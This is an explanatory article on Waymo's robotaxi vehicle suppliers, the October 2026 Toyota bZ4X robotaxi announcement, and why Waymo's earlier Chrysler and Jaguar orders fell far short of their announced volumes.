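# The Toyota bZ4X and Waymo's other robotaxi vehicles: what buying from several carmakers means for its growth

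## What is a Waymo robotaxi made of, and who supplies each part?

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver. It began in 2009 as a project inside Google, took its present name in 2016 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Passengers order a car through a phone app and press a button to start the trip. Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*, put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in 14 US cities.

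Every Waymo robotaxi has two main suppliers. A carmaker builds the base vehicle, which is the car without self-driving equipment, including its body, seats, battery, motor, steering and brakes. Waymo supplies the Waymo Driver, its name for the sensors, onboard computer and software that drive the car. Combining the two is called integration, and a third company may take part in it. In Arizona, Waymo does this work with Magna, a Canadian maker of car parts. While the project was still part of Google, it tried making its own car, a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals that it showed in 2014. It later went back to putting its technology into other companies' vehicles and has done so ever since.

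The Waymo Driver is Waymo's self-driving system, and Waymo calls its successive versions generations. The Chrysler Pacifica minivan carried the fourth generation. The Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV, carries the fifth, according to TechNewsWorld's *Waymo Builds Arizona Factory To Grow Robotaxi Fleet*. The sixth debuted on the Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese brand Zeekr. Since the Pacifica, Waymo has used or announced five vehicle platforms, which are car models adapted to carry the Driver. The newest is the Toyota bZ4X, an electric SUV that Waymo and Toyota presented in October 2026.

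The deal behind the Ojai shows the usual division of labor. Under the plan announced by Waymo (2021), Zeekr's parent company, Geely, would provide a vehicle designed in Sweden for ride-hailing, and Waymo would integrate its Driver into it. Waymo runs the taxi service itself. This arrangement spares Waymo the cost of becoming a carmaker, but Waymo can add robotaxis only when another company sells it suitable cars.

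### Level 4 and driver assistance

SAE International, a society that writes vehicle standards, maintains a scale of automated driving from 0 to 5, and Waymo's robotaxis work at Level 4. A footnote in the Japanese text of Toyota's bZ4X announcement, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), defines Level 4 as the system doing all of the driving under limited conditions. Those conditions may be a mapped part of a city, certain kinds of road or certain weather. Within them, the passenger has no duties. If a part fails or the conditions change, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, since there may be nobody on board who can drive.

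The limits can tighten after a service opens. In November 2026 Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its US cities after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them in that state. The cars were still Level 4 vehicles, but they had fewer roads to drive on.

Driver assistance can look like self-driving from the back seat for minutes at a time, but it still needs a human driver. At Level 2, the car can steer and keep its speed and distance, while the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over at once when needed. Carmakers sell this on ordinary cars. Hyundai (2026) plans "Level 2 assisted driving technology" for an electric SUV in India, and "Level 2+" for a mass-produced model in 2028. The plus sign is an industry label for a more capable assistant and isn't part of SAE's scale.

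Level 2 and Level 4 systems differ in who has to respond when something goes wrong. If a Level 2 system fails to detect a cyclist, or the steering motor fails, the person in the driver's seat is supposed to take over. A Level 4 car has to cope without that person. Waymo has remote staff in the United States and the Philippines who help when a car meets a situation it can't resolve, but the company says they only give guidance, which the system may accept or reject, and do not drive. They could hardly act as a backup for brakes that fail at 40 miles an hour, so that backup has to be in the car.

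### From the car factory to the first ride

The last stages of production are best documented for the I-PACE, in Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). Jaguar supplies the electric SUV, which then goes to a 239,000-square-foot (about 22,000-square-meter) plant in Mesa, near Phoenix, where Waymo and Magna integrate the self-driving system.

There the car gets its sensors, its computer and the wiring that connects them to the vehicle's power supply and controls. CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Partners With Waymo To Produce An IONIQ 5 Robotaxi* (2026) describes a large unit on the Hyundai's roof that holds cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with pulses of laser light. The bumpers carry radar, ultrasonic sensors and more lidar. The connections to the vehicle matter as much as the sensors, because the computer steers and brakes through them.

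The next step is calibration, which measures the exact position and angle of each sensor on the car. The software needs these measurements to combine what the sensors detect into one picture of the street. The effect of a small error in angle grows with distance. If a camera points one degree away from the angle recorded in the software, a pedestrian 100 meters ahead will appear about 1.7 meters to one side, nearly half the width of a traffic lane. Sensors are never in precisely the same place on two cars, even of the same model, so each car has to be measured separately.

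Waymo then checks that the whole system works and clears the car to carry people. The company reported in 2025 that new procedures at the end of the production line had greatly cut the time and cost of this step. A car for the Phoenix fleet can drive itself out of the plant and pick up its first public passenger less than 30 minutes later. For other cities, Waymo ships the car to a local depot, where the fleet's cars are charged, cleaned and repaired, and it can enter service within hours of arriving.

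Those are Waymo's own figures, and they apply to a model it had already been running for years. Thirty minutes is enough to check that another I-PACE works like the others. A new platform needs far more testing because a different body changes where the sensors sit, what they can detect, and how the car brakes and turns. Waymo has to test its driving system in the new vehicle on the road and assemble a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to operate with no human driver. Waymo began testing the Ojai in July 2024 and opened it to all its riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix about two years later, in August 2026. The bZ4X has yet to go through this stage. Toyota (2026) describes the first operations in Japan, in 2027, as a period to "test and validate" the fleet.

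The distance between the car factory and the integration plant varies by vehicle. Zeekr builds the Ojai's body in the Chinese port city of Ningbo and, as Popa reported, ships it to Arizona as a stripped shell. Hyundai assembles the Ioniq 5 in Georgia, so that car crosses much of the United States before it gets its sensors. Toyota intends to assemble the bZ4X and fit Waymo's hardware at the same plant, Takaoka in Toyota City. If that works, cars for Tokyo won't need to go through Arizona.

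### What the base vehicle has to provide

Waymo could not simply buy 1,000 cars from a dealer and bolt sensors to them, mainly because an ordinary car relies on its driver as the backup. If the power assistance for the steering fails, a person can still turn the wheel, and if the brake booster fails, a person can press the pedal harder. Without a driver, one dead motor or blown fuse could leave a moving car with no steering. A Level 4 car therefore needs a second means of steering and a second means of braking, with a power supply that the same fault will not disable.

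The carmaker installs the backup systems because they lie deep in the vehicle and are hard to add later. When Waymo (2024) announced its agreement with Hyundai, it said the Ioniq 5 would arrive with "redundant hardware" but gave no details. Popa specifies redundant steering and braking. Motional, the self-driving company of Hyundai's own group, lists backups for navigation, steering, braking and power in its own robotaxi, which is based on the same model. Waymo's cars probably share much of this. Hyundai has made a business of building such cars, which it calls its autonomous vehicle "foundry", after the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Waymo was the first customer.

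The second requirement is electronic control. Waymo's computer must steer, brake, accelerate and change gear by sending electrical signals, and the car must send back confirmation that it carried out each command. The same applies to the indicators, headlights, wipers and door locks. Many new cars already have motors that can do most of this, for parking aids and cruise control, but the carmaker's software controls those motors and limits what they can do. The carmaker therefore has to give Waymo access to these controls and keep them stable, since a change to the braking software could alter how the car responds to Waymo's commands. This requires Waymo to work more closely with the carmaker than a taxi firm does with its dealer.

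The equipment also takes up space and electricity. Sensors need a clear view from the roof and corners of the car, while the computer needs protection and cooling. In an electric car, all of it draws on the battery that drives the car. A robotaxi loses fares whenever it is plugged in, unlike a private car, which can charge while it is parked for most of the day. This is why Waymo emphasized the Ioniq 5's long range and its 800-volt electrical system, which allows very fast charging.

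When a passenger leaves a robotaxi's door ajar, there is no driver to shut it, so a car with ordinary doors has to wait in the street until somebody comes by. Hyundai is supplying power doors for this or a very similar reason. The bZ4X will have automatic doors and a power liftgate, which Toyota presents as features for comfort and easier access.

Finally, Waymo needs a carmaker that will keep the model in production for years. Each platform takes a long round of engineering and testing, which is worthwhile only if Waymo can spread it over many vehicles. Robotaxis also cover long distances and get dented, so Waymo needs spare parts long after production ends. Waymo took its final I-PACE delivery from Jaguar in early 2025, when it had just over 1,500 cars in service. It planned to turn more than 2,000 further I-PACEs into robotaxis by the end of 2026, after which it would need a different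 car. The Hyundai agreement, by contrast, provides for "significant volume over multiple years". CleanTechnica argues that a more affordable car in dependable supply would also let Waymo standardize the equipment it fits and lower the cost of each robotaxi.

### The five platforms in December 2026

Two of the five models, the I-PACE and the Ojai, carry Waymo passengers today. Waymo retired the Pacifica in 2023, and the bZ4X has not yet begun trial operations.

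Waymo's Ioniq 5s have been test vehicles. InsideEVs' *Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Hit The Road For Testing* described tests in San Francisco with a person driving. The driverless Ioniq 5s that carry paying passengers in Las Vegas, where Waymo also operates, are Motional's. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, reported that Motional opened its service there with Uber in the first week of December.

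Popa wrote on September 21 that the first cars meant for more than testing would arrive "this quarter", meaning by the end of that month. Hyundai, which is building them, had said in August that it would deliver the first ones in the fourth quarter, which ends on December 31. Hyundai's date is the better guide. After delivery, the cars still have to go through integration in Arizona before they can enter service.

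Toyota did not say in its announcement which generation of the Driver the bZ4X will use. The sixth is the natural guess because it is the newest one on the road.

| Vehicle platform | Carmaker | Base vehicle assembled in | Integration in | Driver generation | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler Pacifica | Chrysler | | | Fourth | Retired in 2023 |
| Jaguar I-PACE | Jaguar | | Mesa, Arizona (later cars) | Fifth | In service |
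| Ojai | Zeekr (Geely) | Ningbo, China | Mesa, Arizona | Sixth | In service |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Hyundai | Georgia, United States | Arizona | Sixth | In testing |
| Toyota bZ4X | Toyota | Toyota City, Japan | Toyota City, Japan | | Announced |

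## What did Toyota and Waymo announce in October 2026?

On October 30, 2026, Toyota and Waymo presented a robotaxi version of the bZ4X. Toyota will build it in Japan, and the two companies will start operating it there in 2027. Their partnership had been public for 18 months, but they had not yet named a car, a factory or a start date.

### The preliminary agreement of April 2025

Toyota (2025) published the first agreement on April 30 of that year. The companies wanted to develop a new vehicle platform for autonomous driving and find ways to use Waymo's technology in the cars Toyota sells to private buyers (known in the industry as personally owned vehicles).

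Toyota and Waymo committed to little. They had agreed "to explore a collaboration" whose scope would change as they talked, and they named no model, country or year. Transport Topics' *Toyota Starts Collaboration on Autonomous Cars With Waymo* reports that they did not disclose the terms of the deal and were still working out how it might lead to products. A Waymo spokesperson was more definite in Reuters' *Toyota, Waymo explore collaboration to speed up self-driving tech* (2025), saying that Toyota would build the platform and Waymo would put it in its own fleet.

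Toyota also gave a role to Woven by Toyota, the group's software company, which has itself worked on automated driving. Toyota called Woven its "strategic enabler" in the partnership but did not explain the phrase. Woven by Toyota's *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025) is hardly more specific. In it, the company stressed its experience in adapting advanced technology for mass production and said everything was "still in its preliminary stages".

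For their "new autonomous vehicle platform", Toyota and Waymo chose an electric SUV that Toyota was already selling. This was probably quicker for Waymo than developing a new vehicle, since an existing model comes with a design, suppliers and spare parts. The phrase could also have meant a vehicle designed from scratch for driverless use. Automotive News Europe read it that way and expected another dedicated vehicle alongside the e-Palette, Toyota's existing automated-vehicle platform.

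Little more came out until March 27, 2026, when Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, spoke to the press in Tokyo. The Road to Autonomy's *Will Tokyo Be Waymo’s First Toyota Market?* quotes him as saying that Waymo planned to work with Toyota in Japan and that the two were "exploring together" what they could do. The newsletter concluded that exploration was over and design had begun. His words gave little support for that conclusion, but seven months later Toyota showed a car with its sensors in place, so the newsletter was probably right.

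### The terms of October 30

The announcement is unclear about how much will start in Japan in 2027. According to the subtitle of the English release, the companies will "begin scaling" a fleet of bZ4X robotaxis that year. In the body, Toyota describes the same event as initial operations to test and validate the fleet, which is an earlier stage. A company validates a fleet to find out whether the cars work before it adds more of them.

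Toyota's Japanese text has no equivalent of "scaling". In the subtitle, the company announces only that the cars will start running in Japan in 2027. In the body, it promises initial operations that *include* testing and validation, which makes paying passengers in the first year seem slightly more possible than the English does. The safest reading is that some bZ4Xs will be on Japanese roads in 2027 and will spend much of their time being prepared for service.

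Waymo took about two years to get the Ojai from first tests to service for all riders in three cities. At the same pace, a car that began testing in 2027 would reach the general public around 2029. The bZ4X could take less time if Waymo has already begun testing it out of public view, or more if the first cars need changes.

After Japan, the companies plan to take the car to the United Kingdom and "other Waymo-serviced markets" in "the following years". In the Japanese version of the release, which is even less specific, Toyota expects to introduce the car in one market after another over several years. Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, wrote that the cars would join fleets in London and other cities in 2028. Toyota's release doesn't give that date in either language, and it doesn't mention London. The year 2028 is only the earliest that "the following years"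 could mean.

Waymo already serves many American cities, so "Waymo-serviced markets" could include the United States, though the companies did not name the country. Pappas (2026), in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*, treated the question as open.

The most concrete term is that Toyota is to assemble the vehicles and integrate Waymo's sensors and computers "under one roof" at its Takaoka plant in Aichi Prefecture, central Japan. Toyota takes over the integration from Waymo and Magna, and Waymo has to deliver the equipment to Japan.

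The promise covers only hardware. The companies did not say who will calibrate the sensors, who will decide whether a finished car is fit to carry people, or whether the robotaxis will share a production line with ordinary bZ4Xs. They described the cars as "high-volume", but the Japanese term means a mass-produced car, so it refers to production of the ordinary bZ4X and doesn't indicate the number of robotaxis.

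Toyota and Waymo also qualified the word "first", writing of Japan's first fully autonomous ride-hailing service using mass-produced cars made in Japan. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that Toyota would launch the country's first driverless taxis. That leaves out the condition about where the cars come from and makes Toyota sound like the operator. But in the release, Toyota executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima spoke of reaching customers "through Waymo's ride-hailing service".

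### What the companies left out

Toyota and Waymo called the announcement the "next phase" of their collaboration, building on the preliminary agreement. They did not mention a purchase contract, and "next phase" could describe anything from a firm order to a shared plan. They did not say how many cars Toyota will build, what Waymo will pay for them, how long the arrangement will last or which generation of the Waymo Driver the cars will use. They also named no city or date for the first public ride.

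The missing detail that matters most for Waymo's growth is how many bZ4Xs Toyota will supply. Hyundai's agreement with Waymo has no public total either, but it refers to significant volume over several years. Toyota made no comparable statement about the bZ4X. It said the partnership would speed up the spread of Level 4 vehicles around the world, but that ambition doesn't guarantee Waymo any cars.

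The only related figure comes from a separate announcement, *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, which Waymo published on September 14, 2026. In it, Waymo and its Japanese partners described a Tokyo service that would start with a small fleet and grow gradually to around 100 vehicles. They did not mention Toyota or the bZ4X. Even if all 100 were bZ4Xs, a large car factory could build them in less than a day. At that scale, the pace would depend on testing and permits much more than on Takaoka's capacity.

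Waymo plans to give its first driverless rides to the public in Tokyo in 2027, if the authorities approve and its own validation is complete. The bZ4X is due to begin initial operations in Japan the same year, but neither announcement links the first public rides to the new car. Waymo has been testing I-PACEs in Tokyo since 2025, and The Road to Autonomy expected in the spring that the service would open with those and switch to Toyotas later. That order still looks more likely, because Waymo knows the I-PACE well and has yet to validate the bZ4X.

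*Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, a News On Japan article that draws on a Japanese television report, says the companies have not decided where the cars will run and will settle service areas and operating conditions in the coming months. Herger wrote that the bZ4Xs would go to Tokyo, which is a reasonable assumption because Waymo is preparing its Japanese service there.

### The car

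The robotaxi is an updated Japanese-market bZ4X, a model Toyota now sells in North America as the bZ. According to Pappas, it carries sensors on its roof and spoiler, on both bumpers, on the fenders at the front and on the tailgate. Otherwise its body matches the standard car's, in plain white with Waymo's name on the doors.

Sensors low on the corners, in the bumpers and fenders, can cover the ground right beside the vehicle, where a child or a curb might be. A roof unit has a long view over other cars, but the vehicle's body blocks its view of that area. Toyota hasn't published the type or number of sensors, so it's hard to tell from their positions how this set compares with the one on the Ojai.

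Toyota has added automatic doors, a power liftgate and ambient lighting, and it advertises generous rear legroom. These are sensible choices for a car whose passengers mostly sit in the back and load their own luggage. The companies did not mention backup steering or braking, although Waymo did mention redundant hardware when it announced the Hyundai agreement. Little can be concluded from the omission, since a press release is not an engineering document.

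Toyota gave no specification for the robotaxi. For the ordinary production car, Pappas listed these figures:

| | Ordinary bZ4X, according to Pappas |
|---|---|
| Battery | 74.7 kWh |
| Motors | One or two |
| Maximum power | 160 kW (214 hp) |
| Range, WLTP test | Up to 505 km (314 miles) |
| Range, EPA test | 406 km (252 miles) |

WLTP is the laboratory test that European carmakers use, and EPA is the American one, which usually gives a lower range for the same car. The list seems to mix two versions of the bZ4X. The 160 kW and the 252 miles match the car Toyota sold before its 2025 update, while the 74.7 kWh battery belongs to the updated car, which has a longer range and, in its two-motor form, more power. The battery size is the most reliable figure in the list.

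A robotaxi would not achieve any of these ranges, because Waymo's equipment drains the battery even when the car is stopped. For illustration, if the sensors and computer needed 1 kilowatt, they would use 10 kWh over a ten-hour shift, or about 13 percent of the battery, in addition to the energy used for driving. At 2 kilowatts, they would use more than a quarter of the battery. Heating and air conditioning also use energy, and the roof sensors increase drag. The more energy the bZ4X loses in these ways, the more often it will have to leave the street to charge, but Toyota and Waymo have published nothing about these losses.

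### What each company stands to gain

Waymo gets a car for countries that drive on the left. Jiji Press pointed out that right-hand-drive cars are the norm in Britain and Japan, so one version of the bZ4X could serve both. Waymo also needs new cars because Jaguar has delivered its last I-PACE.

The Road to Autonomy, a newsletter openly optimistic about Waymo, saw three advantages in Toyota, especially for the Tokyo market: it can match hardware to software in mass production and export the result, its respected name might help with regulators and the public, and it has enormous production capacity. The plan for the United Kingdom supports the export argument. The value of Toyota's name is plausible but hard to measure. Toyota does have the capacity, but Waymo benefits only from the part that Toyota agrees to use for robotaxis.

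Toyota's immediate gain is getting a Level 4 car onto Japanese roads without having to finish its own Level 4 system. It can also learn from a company that runs such cars every day. The agreement includes work on how Waymo's operating data and experience could improve safety for other road users. Nakajima said Toyota would meanwhile keep studying how to connect vehicles with traffic infrastructure.

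Toyota has spread its risk, too. According to Automotive News Europe, Toyota has stakes in Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving cars; May Mobility, an American robotaxi company that uses Toyota's Sienna minivan; and Aurora, which automates trucks. If Waymo's service in Japan disappoints, Toyota has other partners. Neither company announced an exclusive deal, so Waymo can't assume it will be the only robotaxi company to get cars from Toyota.

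Toyota is risking its reputation, because a serious crash in a Waymo bZ4X would involve a car with Toyota's badge, whoever wrote the software. Transport Topics described the company as very cautious about introducing new technology because it wants to protect its standing as a safe manufacturer.

This may be why the announcement features Waymo's safety record so prominently. In it, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the company is "up to 20x safer than human drivers" in serious crash injuries. The figure comes from an analysis that Waymo (2026) published in September, covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the company estimates human drivers would have had, or one-twentieth as many.

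The words "up to" matter because the reduction for crashes with any injury was 82 percent, which makes Waymo between five and six times as safe by that measure. Both results are very good, but they come from American streets and must be based mostly on the I-PACE, since the Ojai opened to all riders only in August. The software largely carries over to a new car, but the bZ4X has no safety record yet, and the analysis includes no city where traffic drives on the left.

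### Privately owned Toyotas and Woven's software

Toyota and Waymo have made much less progress on their second aim from 2025 than on their first. In April of that year, they wanted to explore how Waymo's technology could improve Toyota's next generation of private cars. In October 2026, they wrote that they would "continue to explore the future of autonomous driving technology" for such cars. After 18 months, they had not announced a model, date or feature. The newer statement also does not specify that the technology would be Waymo's.

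Press accounts made the plan sound firmer than the October 2026 announcement did. Pappas wrote that the companies were actively researching ways to put Waymo's system into private Toyotas, and Herger called this a strategy that Toyota continues to pursue. Both fairly describe what the companies said they wanted in 2025.

It is also unclear what sort of product this would be. In the April 2025 agreement, Toyota spoke of both driver assistance and automated driving in private cars. Toyota could use parts of Waymo's software to make a better Level 2 system. The Road to Autonomy discussed a possible contest with Tesla in this market. A more ambitious product would be a private car that drives itself at Level 4.

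The second product is much harder than a robotaxi in some respects. Waymo maintains its own cars and keeps them within areas it has prepared. A private owner may leave mud on a sensor, have a bumper replaced at a local garage, or drive to a town Waymo has never mapped. The cost of the equipment is another obstacle, because a family car earns no fares to cover it.

Jiji Press reported that Toyota also plans to start making passenger cars with a self-driving system in 2028, using artificial intelligence it developed itself. This is so far the only dated plan for self-driving in private Toyotas. The agency did not give the level of automation, and "self-driving" in a news report can mean anything from Level 2 upward. Toyota could well use its own system for ordinary driving and Waymo's for something more ambitious later.

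This leaves Woven's role unclear. Toyota originally meant the company to develop this kind of software, and Herger, who calls it by its former name, Woven Planet, asked what would become of it. In October 2026 Toyota mentioned Woven only in connection with the work on road safety and Waymo's operating data, not with building the bZ4X robotaxi. The Japanese text says the safety work could lead to later collaboration, so Woven may still help bring Waymo's technology to private cars. Woven could just as well be developing the system planned for 2028, in which case Toyota would be working on an alternative to Waymo's technology while building Waymo's cars.

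## Which vehicles has Waymo used before, and what became of its earlier orders?

Waymo used Toyota vehicles before the bZ4X. When Google began its self-driving project in 2009, it put sensors on the Toyota Prius, a small hybrid, and it later added the Lexus RX 450h, a hybrid SUV from Toyota's luxury brand. Google used both without a partnership with Toyota. According to Waymo (2020), its first carmaker partner was Fiat Chrysler, in 2016. Two years later, Waymo announced deals with Fiat Chrysler and Jaguar for up to 82,000 cars, but it received no more than about 4,000.

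### The test cars and the Firefly

By October 2010 Google had spent almost two years testing seven cars on public roads, most of them Priuses. In May 2012 Nevada licensed a modified Prius, the first license for a self-driving car in the United States. Google began using the Lexus that year and eventually ran about two dozen. It used both models for research, with an employee ready to take over. Supply was never a problem because Google needed only enough cars for its engineers to learn from.

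Neither model was built to run without a driver, and Waymo replaced the Lexus with a minivan that was built to do so. In March 2018 Waymo was phasing the Lexus out, according to HotHardware's *Waymo And Jaguar Partner For Fleet Of 20,000 I-PACE Self-Driving Electric SUVs*.

Google's own 2014 prototype was a two-seater called the Firefly. In the fall of 2015, a blind man rode in one through Austin, Texas, becoming the first person to ride in a self-driving car on a public road without a test driver or police escort. Google planned about 100 Fireflies and built dozens. Waymo retired them in June 2017 to concentrate on fitting its technology to other vehicles (Kastrenakes, *Waymo retires its cute self-driving car in favor of minivans*). The Firefly's top speed was 25 miles an hour, which would have been too slow for a taxi on most American main roads. To sell rides in it widely, Waymo would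 also have had to manufacture the car itself or hire a carmaker to do so.

### The Chrysler Pacifica

Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, was willing to modify the Pacifica Hybrid, a plug-in minivan, at the factory for Waymo. The first 100 took six months from the start of the program to the end of assembly, according to Stellantis' *FCA Delivers 100 Uniquely Built Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid Minivans to Waymo* (2016). Four months later, the carmaker agreed to supply 500 more, according to Stellantis' *FCA Delivering Additional 500 Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid Minivans to Waymo’s Self-driving Program* (2017).

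Waymo did much of its early work with these minivans. It began testing them in the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2017, launched its ride-hailing service with them in December 2018, and opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

On May 31, 2018, Fiat Chrysler and Waymo announced an agreement to add "up to 62,000" minivans to Waymo's fleet, with deliveries starting late that year (Stellantis, *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo*, 2018). Fiat Chrysler had already delivered 600.

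Waymo received fewer than 1,000 Pacifica minivans in total, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Pacifica Hybrids Are Going Away In Favor Of An All-EV Fleet*. Hawkins's *Waymo retires its Chrysler Pacifica minivans* gives the same limit for minivans fitted with Waymo's system. The 62,000 minivans were to come on top of the first 600, so fewer than 400 of them, or less than 1 percent, ever arrived.

Waymo withdrew its last Pacificas from service in the spring of 2023. The company explained in *Paving the way toward a fully electric ride-hailing fleet* (2023) that it wanted an all-electric fleet and that using a single model, the I-PACE, would make technical and operational support more efficient. It also wanted to retire the older generation of its Driver. Hawkins also attributed the decision to regulation, citing a 2021 California law requiring self-driving cars to be electric by 2030.

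The change left less time for earning fares, because an electric car can spend 40 minutes or more at a charger. Waymo kept a handful of the minivans for their historical value and, according to Jalopnik, some for mapping new markets. A spokesperson told Hawkins that the rest would be "recycled".

### The Jaguar I-PACE

Two months before the Pacifica deal, Waymo announced a similar one with Jaguar. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build up to 20,000 I-PACEs for Waymo in the first two years of production, and the model was to join the driverless fleet from 2020. Waymo (2018) gave the timing only as "the next few years".

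Waymo and Jaguar said 20,000 cars could provide about a million trips a day, or 50 per car. In May 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week with just over 1,500 cars, or about 24 per car per day. At that rate, all 20,000 Jaguars would have provided fewer than half a million trips a day.

The I-PACE began carrying the public in San Francisco in August 2021, at first in a small trial. It was the only model in Waymo's passenger service from the Pacifica's retirement until the Ojai's arrival. Autocar's *More than 2000 Jaguar I-Pace EVs to become autonomous taxis* confirms that all of the roughly 1,500 cars in the 2025 fleet were I-PACEs. Adding the 2,000 or so that Waymo still had to equip brings the total to about 3,500, a little over a sixth of the number announced. The number delivered must be slightly higher, since this count leaves out any cars Waymo had already scrapped.

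| Vehicle | Years with Google or Waymo | Role | Announced | Built or delivered | Why Waymo stopped using or buying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Prius | From 2009 | Research | | A handful | Google moved to the Lexus |
| Lexus RX 450h | 2012 to about 2018 | Research | | About two dozen | Waymo moved to the Pacifica |
| Firefly | 2014 to 2017 | Prototype | About 100 | Dozens | Waymo chose to equip carmakers' vehicles |
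| Chrysler Pacifica | 2016 to 2023 | Testing, then the first passenger service | 600, then up to 62,000 more | Fewer than 1,000 | Waymo wanted one all-electric model |
| Jaguar I-PACE | 2018 to the present | Main robotaxi | Up to 20,000 | About 3,500 | Jaguar ended production |

### Why so few of the cars arrived

The two agreements of 2018 look more like options than firm orders. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so a deal for up to 62,000 minivans may oblige Waymo to take very few. Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo did not give details of the Pacifica terms. The press sometimes left out "up to", as in the headline of Liedtke (2018), *Waymo to buy 20,000 Jaguars for robotic ride-hailing service*, although the article itself includes it. Three years later, a Waymo spokesperson told Autoblog (2021) that the Chrysler agreements were "fluid and subject to change", which suggests that they were not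 binding purchases.

Waymo could take so few cars because it had options to buy them. It most likely wanted so few because driverless service developed much more slowly than it had expected. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, had aimed for a fully driverless fleet in Phoenix by the end of 2018. Stern's *Drivers Needed* reports that the service that opened that December still had people behind the wheel. A robotaxi with an employee in it costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so buying thousands made little sense.

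The following May, Waymo passed 1,000 riders in an area of roughly 100 square miles (260 square kilometers) near Phoenix, often with safety drivers still on board (Fortune, 2019). The full Pacifica order would have supplied about 62,000 minivans, or roughly 62 per rider. An employee who joined Waymo in 2017 heard that the fleet would reach nine cities within 18 months, but according to Autoblog, the service had not expanded beyond Phoenix by August 2021.

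Waymo could not have equipped the cars quickly anyway. Autoblog described engineers taking finished cars apart and putting them back together by hand, although Krafcik had said in 2018 that there was "not a lot in assembly". A person familiar with the work said that one misplaced wire could take days to find. A former employee said that in early 2021 Waymo was trying to produce 5 to 10 vehicles a day at its Detroit plant. Waymo disputed this. If the figure was right, equipping 82,000 cars there would have taken more than 30 years, even at 10 a day and 250 working days a year.

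Autoblog's sources also said that Waymo had sharply cut its parts orders for the minivans and received far fewer Jaguars than expected. Waymo replied that it was not short of cars from its suppliers and was meeting its undisclosed internal targets for the Jaguar. If that is true, the carmakers did not hold Waymo back in 2021.

The hardware was changing too. Waymo's drawing for the Jaguar announcement showed an I-PACE with the fourth-generation Driver, but the car entered service with the fifth. If Waymo had equipped tens of thousands of Pacificas in 2019, they would have had a system it was about to replace.

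Cost probably mattered, though there is less evidence for it. The press estimated in 2018 that the Jaguar order was worth more than $1 billion, or about $50,000 a car, before Waymo added its equipment. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2024 that a finished Waymo robotaxi cost over $120,000. At $120,000 each, 20,000 cars would cost $2.4 billion, slightly more than the $2.25 billion Waymo announced in its first round of outside funding in March 2020.

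The pandemic only partly explains why Waymo fell behind its plans, because the company was already far behind in 2019. Waymo suspended its passenger service from March to October 2020, which must have set back the Jaguar I-PACE more than the Pacifica, since the I-PACE was due to join the fleet that year. By early 2022, Waymo had only about 700 vehicles in California and Arizona, and Jalopnik noted that many of them were not in active use.

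### Partnerships that brought no robotaxis

Waymo also signed agreements with carmakers that never supplied it with a robotaxi. In June 2019, Renault and Nissan agreed with Waymo to study driverless passenger and delivery services in France and Japan. The agreement was exclusive for an initial period, but it included no order for cars. Renault and Waymo later studied a possible route between Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport and the La Défense business district. The partners never opened a service in either country, and Waymo is now preparing its Tokyo service with other companies.

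In June 2020, Volvo chose Waymo as its exclusive global partner for Level 4 driving. The agreement also covered two related brands, Polestar and Lynk & Co, and the first planned project was a new electric vehicle for ride-hailing. No Volvo robotaxi joined Waymo's fleet, but the plan may have led to a vehicle from another brand owned by Volvo's parent company, Geely. Eighteen months after the Volvo agreement, Waymo turned to Geely's Zeekr for the Swedish-designed van that became the Ojai.

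Fiat Chrysler signed its own exclusive agreement with Waymo the month after Volvo did. According to Stellantis' *FCA and Waymo Further Expand Autonomous Driving Technology Partnership* (2020), Waymo agreed to bring its Level 4 system to the carmaker's full range, starting with the Ram ProMaster delivery van. In 2023 Jalopnik reported that Waymo still planned delivery trials with the van, but Waymo added no new Fiat Chrysler model to its taxi service.

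The carmakers had promised to work only with Waymo on Level 4, while Waymo remained free to sign with others. This gave Waymo a wide choice of possible suppliers, but the carmakers had no assurance that it would buy anything.

Toyota's plans for private cars also have a precedent. In 2018 Waymo and Fiat Chrysler said they were starting talks about putting Waymo's system in a car for private buyers, but eight years later no such Chrysler is on sale. Fortune reported at the time that the talks were at an early stage and that any license would have been non-exclusive.

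### The end of I-PACE production

Jaguar stopped building the I-PACE in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with Waymo. The brand planned to sell fewer cars and was preparing a smaller range of expensive electric models, the first priced at about £100,000. Adrian Mardell, then head of Jaguar Land Rover, told investors that the five models Jaguar was dropping made almost no profit, according to Top Gear's *Jaguar has stopped building the XE, XF and F-Type* (2024).

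Waymo was too small a customer to stop Jaguar from closing the I-PACE line. InsideEVs reported in July 2024 that I-PACE sales had peaked at just over 17,000 in 2019 and would reach roughly 70,000 in all. Waymo's 3,500 or so equaled about 5 percent of that total. If Waymo had taken the full 20,000, Jaguar might have had a reason to keep the line open longer, or at least to consult Waymo about closing it.

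Magna built the I-PACE for Jaguar under contract in Graz, Austria, until late 2024, according to *Waymo Is Far From Done With The Jaguar I-Pace* (Levin, 2025). Magna also helps Waymo fit its equipment in Arizona, so when production ended, Waymo lost its source of new cars but kept its integration partner.

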